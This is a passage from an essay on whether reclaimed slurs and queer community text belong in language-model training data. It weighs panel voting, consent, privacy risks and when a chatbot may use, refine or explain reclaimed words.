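Each group could instead set the rule for the slurs that target it, with Black people deciding about the n-word and gay and trans people about the f-slur. This is fair in principle, but some pages contain both words, and some people belong to both groups. One annotator for Chance and colleagues was uncomfortable judging posts that also mentioned groups they didn't belong to. A model also learns from a single corpus, so two groups can't have different rules for the same page unless the developer trains two models. Separate settings are more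 practical in the finished chatbot, where each user could choose whether it writes a reclaimed slur in full.

The developer could also publish the panel's vote on each page it judged, such as four to keep and two to remove, so that anyone who used the corpus could choose their own cut-off. This fits Chance and colleagues' view that disagreement is information about a community and should not be averaged away as error. Publishing the votes gives the final decision back to developers, but outsiders can at least see what they chose. The votes should not include names, because naming a panellist could reveal that they are queer.

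More discussion might settle some disputes. Sheppard and colleagues describe PARQAIR-MH, a mental-health project that would use several rounds of anonymous surveys to help queer people reach a consensus. Repeated rounds could clear up a missed song reference, but they are unlikely to change the mind of someone who finds the word unbearable. If a panel still disagrees about a page, masking seems a reasonable compromise, because the model can learn from the page without learning to write the slur.

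### The case for leaving the text out

Even a unanimous panel can't consent on behalf of the people who wrote the pages. Laurençon and colleagues concede that with crawled text it is "next to impossible to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent". Jernite and colleagues treat control over whether one's data is included as a right. On that view, a developer who adds a queer forum to a corpus without asking its members has wronged them, even if the resulting model treats gay people better.

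Training also takes in-group speech to people outside the group. The drag performer wrote her greeting for a bar full of regulars, and putting it on the bar's website doesn't mean she wanted a chatbot to imitate it for strangers. She could reasonably see the imitation as another case of outsiders taking something that wasn't theirs.

The most serious objection is that data about queer people can expose them. In their audit of speech datasets, Sheppard and colleagues mention attempts to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces and the use of location data to target trans healthcare providers. Text carries risks too. Islam and Zaman cite researchers who recovered training examples, some with personal information, from a model's output. A coming-out post that gives the author's name and home town could resurface in the same way. Harassers could also use a public allowlist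 of queer sites to find targets.

### Removal without consent

Developers who remove the text are also making a choice for queer people. A filter may delete a drag performer's routine without her permission and keep a newspaper column that attacks her. Web crawls collect almost all their text without the writers' consent, so a developer who cared about consent would have to apply the same standard to the columnist, the forum and everyone else. That would mean honouring refusals from any site and seeking permission for particular collections, rather than searching for slurs.

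Privacy is an equally weak reason for a slur filter. The filter would delete a comedy routine on a public website because it contained a slur, but keep a teenager's coming-out post that gave their full name and contained no slurs. Removing names and addresses, or leaving out personal forums, would protect the teenager much better.

Some people want their speech made public. Sheppard and colleagues describe StammerTalk, a project led by people who stutter, whose members pushed for the public release of their recordings. The researchers say that publishing queer speech could similarly help people be "out and proud", but could also make them targets. A developer who excludes a whole group to protect it overrules the members who would have agreed to be included.

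The risks depend on the kind of text. A queer magazine publishes for strangers under its writers' names, while someone on a small support forum may not realise that a crawler can read their posts. A developer could ask magazines, performers and charities for permission and leave support forums out by default. This would still favour people who can safely be out, so the model would learn less from those who can't. I don't see a way to avoid that loss without taking text from the people most at risk.

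### Whether a model may use reclaimed language

Whether a chatbot has standing to use a reclaimed word depends on the word and how the chatbot uses it. Gay and trans people have offered "queer" to everyone as a name, so a chatbot can write about queer history just as a newspaper can. They haven't done this with the f-slur, whose friendly use, on Jeshion's account, expresses a shared experience of discrimination, which a chatbot hasn't had.

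Bianchi's exception for outsiders whose attitude is clear from the setting leaves slightly more room for a chatbot to use a slur, because someone could argue that users know its developer has trained it to be respectful. But a chatbot talks to millions of people, some of whom will have had the word shouted at them that morning, and there is little benefit in greeting any of them with it.

The case is different if the drag performer asks a chatbot to improve her opening joke. She will be the one saying the words to her own audience, so the chatbot doesn't need the right to use them itself. If it refuses, it treats her act as abuse. The chatbot can't check that she is a drag performer, and a homophobe could tell it the same story, but he would gain little from a joke built on a word he can type himself. A request for a hundred insults aimed at a named person is far more dangerous, and a developer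 can have the chatbot refuse it no matter who asks.

Explaining a slur requires even less permission. If a gay teenager asks what a friend meant by the f-slur, a chatbot can answer without repeating the word. That would satisfy even Anderson and Lepore, who think people should avoid mentioning slurs at all, but the chatbot can explain what the friend meant only if it has learned how friends use the word.

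These rules all cover what a model writes, so they give a developer no reason to delete the drag routine from a chatbot's training data. The argument for deletion is stronger for a model released without post-training, which might greet a stranger with the slurs the performer uses for her regulars.
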